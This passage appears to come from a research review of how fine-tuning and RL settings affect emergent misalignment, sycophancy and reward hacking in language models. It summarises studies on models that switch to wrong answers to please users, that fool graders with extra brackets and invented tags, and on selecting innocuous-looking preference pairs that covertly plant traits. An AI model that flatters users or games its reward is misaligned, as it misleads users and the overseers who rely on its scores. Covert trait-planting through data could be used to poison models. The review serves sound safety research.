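Narrow solutions exist, though reaching them seems to take a deliberate constraint. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified a few internal features that caused misalignment in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then penalized fine-tuning for strengthening them. Averaged over six domains and two seeds, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%, so the models did not avoid misalignment merely by learning less. Incoherent answers rose by about 3 percentage points. With prolonged training, however, misalignment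 returned, apparently through other features or layers.

Superficial properties of the data can also be mistaken for effects of training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. In their initial results, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, this rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They also used a lower learning rate for their larger LoRA adapter than for their smallest one, so a difference between the two adapters cannot be attributed to the learning rate alone.

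## Do these settings affect sycophancy and reward hacking?

The learning rate can change when during training a model starts reward hacking, that is, earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend, such as by fooling the program that grades its answers. No published study seems to isolate the effect of learning rate or batch size on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The closest experiments changed the training data, or a penalty on how far the model moves from its starting point.

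### How a slight preference for agreement adds up

Chat models often learn from comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analyzed human preference data in 2023 and found that an answer was more likely to be picked if it matched the user's views.

Suppose people comparing two otherwise equal answers choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. In 100 comparisons, the agreeing answer wins about 10 more times than it loses, which is no larger than the typical chance variation. In 10,000 comparisons, it wins about 1,000 more times than it loses, which is ten times the typical chance variation. A model trained on all 10,000 can therefore learn a preference for agreement that a person would not notice from reading a few of them.

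Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how training then amplifies the preference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chat model to earn high scores. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in score. A 55% preference corresponds to d = 0.2. The second stage also penalizes the chat model, with strength β, for departing from its original answer probabilities. If agreeing answers always score d higher than the others, the ideal solution is

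odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(d/β).

A model that agreed with false claims 20% of the time would then do so 23% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.1. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, so it doesn't include the learning rate or batch size, though both can affect how close a real run gets to that point.

The change also depends on how often the original model agrees with false claims. If it almost never does, training has little to amplify. Real scores vary between answers, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even when such answers score lower on average.

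### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

A model can become sycophantic even when its training comparisons do not visibly favor agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which has the same lead author as the study on steering vectors. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate was the share of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

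This rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here m is the increase in the log-probability of the chosen answer since the start of training, minus the increase for the rejected answer. DPO's β has the same role as the penalty strength in RLHF.

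A language model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. Chosen answers scored 0.010 lower for agreement on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The visible differences between chosen and rejected answers therefore slightly favored less sycophantic answers.

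The hidden cue came from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to 13.6% of challenges and the small one to 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 38%, while swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues also removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible, without reducing sycophancy. This fits a weak signal spread across the data, as does its growth with the number of pairs:

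| Training pairs | Approximate updates | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 156 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 391 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 586 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 781 | 33.0% |

The runs with more pairs also made more updates, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the amount of evidence from the effect of how far the weights moved.

Blank and colleagues trained some students with 12 combinations of β and learning rate. All of these students were less sycophantic than students trained on equally many pairs with OLMo's own recipe, although their learning rates were 60 to 400 times as high. But these runs also used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, batches of 512 instead of 128, eight epochs instead of one, and only the first 20 tokens of each answer. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

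### Selecting pairs that faintly favor a trait

Some ordinary pairs favor a given trait slightly more than others do, and Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a way to find them called logit-linear selection. They write a system prompt s that describes the trait, then score each pair by how much s strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer r⁺ over the rejected answer r⁻:

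w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here p is the user's prompt. If the difference in log-probability is 1.0 without the system prompt and 1.1 with it, the score is 0.1. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and a student model trains on them without the system prompt. In one demonstration, a student learned to answer in Spanish from pairs that contained no Spanish.

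The explanation approximates log-probabilities as the inner product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the user's prompt and answer together. Under this approximation, most pairs have a small positive or negative correlation with any trait, and selection keeps the positive ones. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the scores of 15,000 random pairs typically add up to within about 12 of zero, while those of 15,000 pairs from the top tenth add up to about 2,600. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes on the method, adds the assumption that different models share roughly the same vectors for prompts and answers, which would explain why pairs selected with one model can change another.

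In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), DPO on pairs selected with this method increased sycophancy and other targeted traits more than training on random pairs did. On the OLMo pairs, however, Blank and colleagues found that selection raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points over a random subset. Selection worked better on an older preference dataset. They think the OLMo signal is spread so evenly that no subset contains much more of it than another.

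### When a stronger penalty increases transfer

The ideal RLHF formula implies that a stronger penalty reduces any change in behavior, but Feng and colleagues found the opposite over part of the range they tested. They selected pairs using logit-linear selection with the prompt "You really love owls," trained a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on them with DPO, and counted how many of its short stories featured owls. The last column gives the value of m at which βm = 2.2, where the student's implied preference for the chosen answer reaches 90%.

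| DPO penalty β | Transfer of the owl preference | m needed for a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Little, or the student became incoherent | 110 |
| 0.04 | Present | 55 |
| 0.16 | Stronger at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning | 14 |
| 0.64 | Some or all of the gain disappeared | 3.4 |

The last column suggests a reason. With a small β, the loss keeps pushing the student until the relative probabilities of the two answers have changed enormously, even though each answer has at most 20 tokens. The student may do this by distorting how it treats individual answers instead of adopting the preference they share. With a large β, the push fades before the shared preference has grown much. This explanation is inferred from the loss, and Feng and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the effect to regularization, as they do in their experiments on number lists.

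They tuned the learning rate for each β, as they had for each LoRA rank, and kept the batch size at 64, so a poorly chosen learning rate does not explain the pattern. Accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving up to β = 0.64, so the most accurate setting was not the one with the most transfer.

The effect of LoRA rank is less clear. Low-rank students acquired the owl preference more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones. But *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post from the same team, found that transfer increased with rank when students learned from selected pairs.

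### Gradient noise when a model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers and receives a score for each, so the training data changes as the model does. A standard estimate of the gradient from one answer is

(score − baseline) × ∇log P(answer | prompt).

GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. The noise comes from both the choice of prompts and the random choice of answers. Let V_p be the variance between prompts and V_a the variance between answers to the same prompt. For a fixed baseline and a batch of B answers, with k answers to each prompt, the variance is

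(kV_p + V_a)/B.

If V_p = 1, V_a = 20 and B = 512, the variance is 0.041 with one answer per prompt and 0.055 with eight. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that one answer per prompt gives the lowest variance under these conditions, and reports higher measured variance with eight in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. GRPO needs several answers per prompt to compute its baseline, so it cannot reach this minimum.

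Larger batches reduce the noise much as they do in ordinary training. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the length of the batch gradient fell roughly as B^(−0.47) as the batch size B rose from 256 to 2,048. Pure noise would give an exponent of −0.5, so most of the measured gradient was probably noise. In simulated control tasks, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that GRPO's noise scale grew with the number of steps in a task. *Two Clocks* (2026) reports that the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little further benefit, falls as the learning rate rises.

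A simple model shows how these settings could affect reward hacking. Suppose a model uses an exploit with probability q, the exploit earns d more than an honest answer, and one weight controls the log-odds of using it. The average gradient on that weight is

d × q(1 − q).

When 10% of answers contain the exploit (q = 0.1), the average push toward hacking is about 90 times as strong as at q = 0.001. Hacking therefore starts slowly and then accelerates, because each increase in q produces more rewarded examples. With plain SGD and small steps, doubling the learning rate roughly halves the number of steps before hacking becomes common. Batch size doesn't change the average push, but larger batches make it easier to predict when hacking will start. At q = 0.001, about 6% of batches of 64 answers contain at least one exploit, compared with 64% of batches of 1,024.

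*SimHack* (2026), which predicts reward hacking before a training run, found that changing the learning rate or the number of sampled answers shifted when hacking began. A shift in timing alone does not show that a setting changes how much the model eventually hacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that reward hacking developed faster when the model was trained on a random fifth of the data with other settings fixed.

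### Gradient penalties against reward hacking

The strongest evidence that optimization itself can reduce reward hacking comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that hacked rewards often sit at sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer changes its score a great deal. If the true quality of similar answers is also similar, such a peak must be an error in the score. They therefore maximize

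average score − γ|∇(average score)|²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's gradient cheaply, they shift the weights a little along the score's gradient, measure that gradient again and use the difference.

In one test, Qwen models learned to solve school math problems. Either a fixed rule checked their answers, or a small language model that could see the correct solution judged them. The table gives accuracy on test problems. The KL penalty is the usual one, which keeps the model's answer probabilities close to those of the original model.

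| Training | 0.5 billion weights, rule | 0.5 billion weights, judge | 1.5 billion weights, rule | 1.5 billion weights, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Its gradient norm increased as the hacking began. In the experiments with a judge, the gaps are large at both model sizes, though only the smaller model's results are averaged over three seeds.

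Gradient regularization might help by making updates smaller rather than by finding flatter solutions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes it as mainly controlling the size of updates. However, the KL penalty also restrains the model, and it did worse in all four comparisons. In a separate summarization experiment, Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current model. As the gradient shrank after each reset, sharpness and the reward model's errors also fell. Weakening the KL penalty instead did not work as well.

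A higher learning rate strengthens an implicit gradient penalty, as Barrett and Dherin showed, but it also makes every step longer. The results for an explicit penalty therefore do not imply that raising the learning rate would prevent reward hacking.

The theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose between separate tokens. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor a maximum that is flat but wrong. A reward model that gives high scores to agreement, however the answer is worded, might have such a maximum. The paper's experiments did not measure sycophancy.
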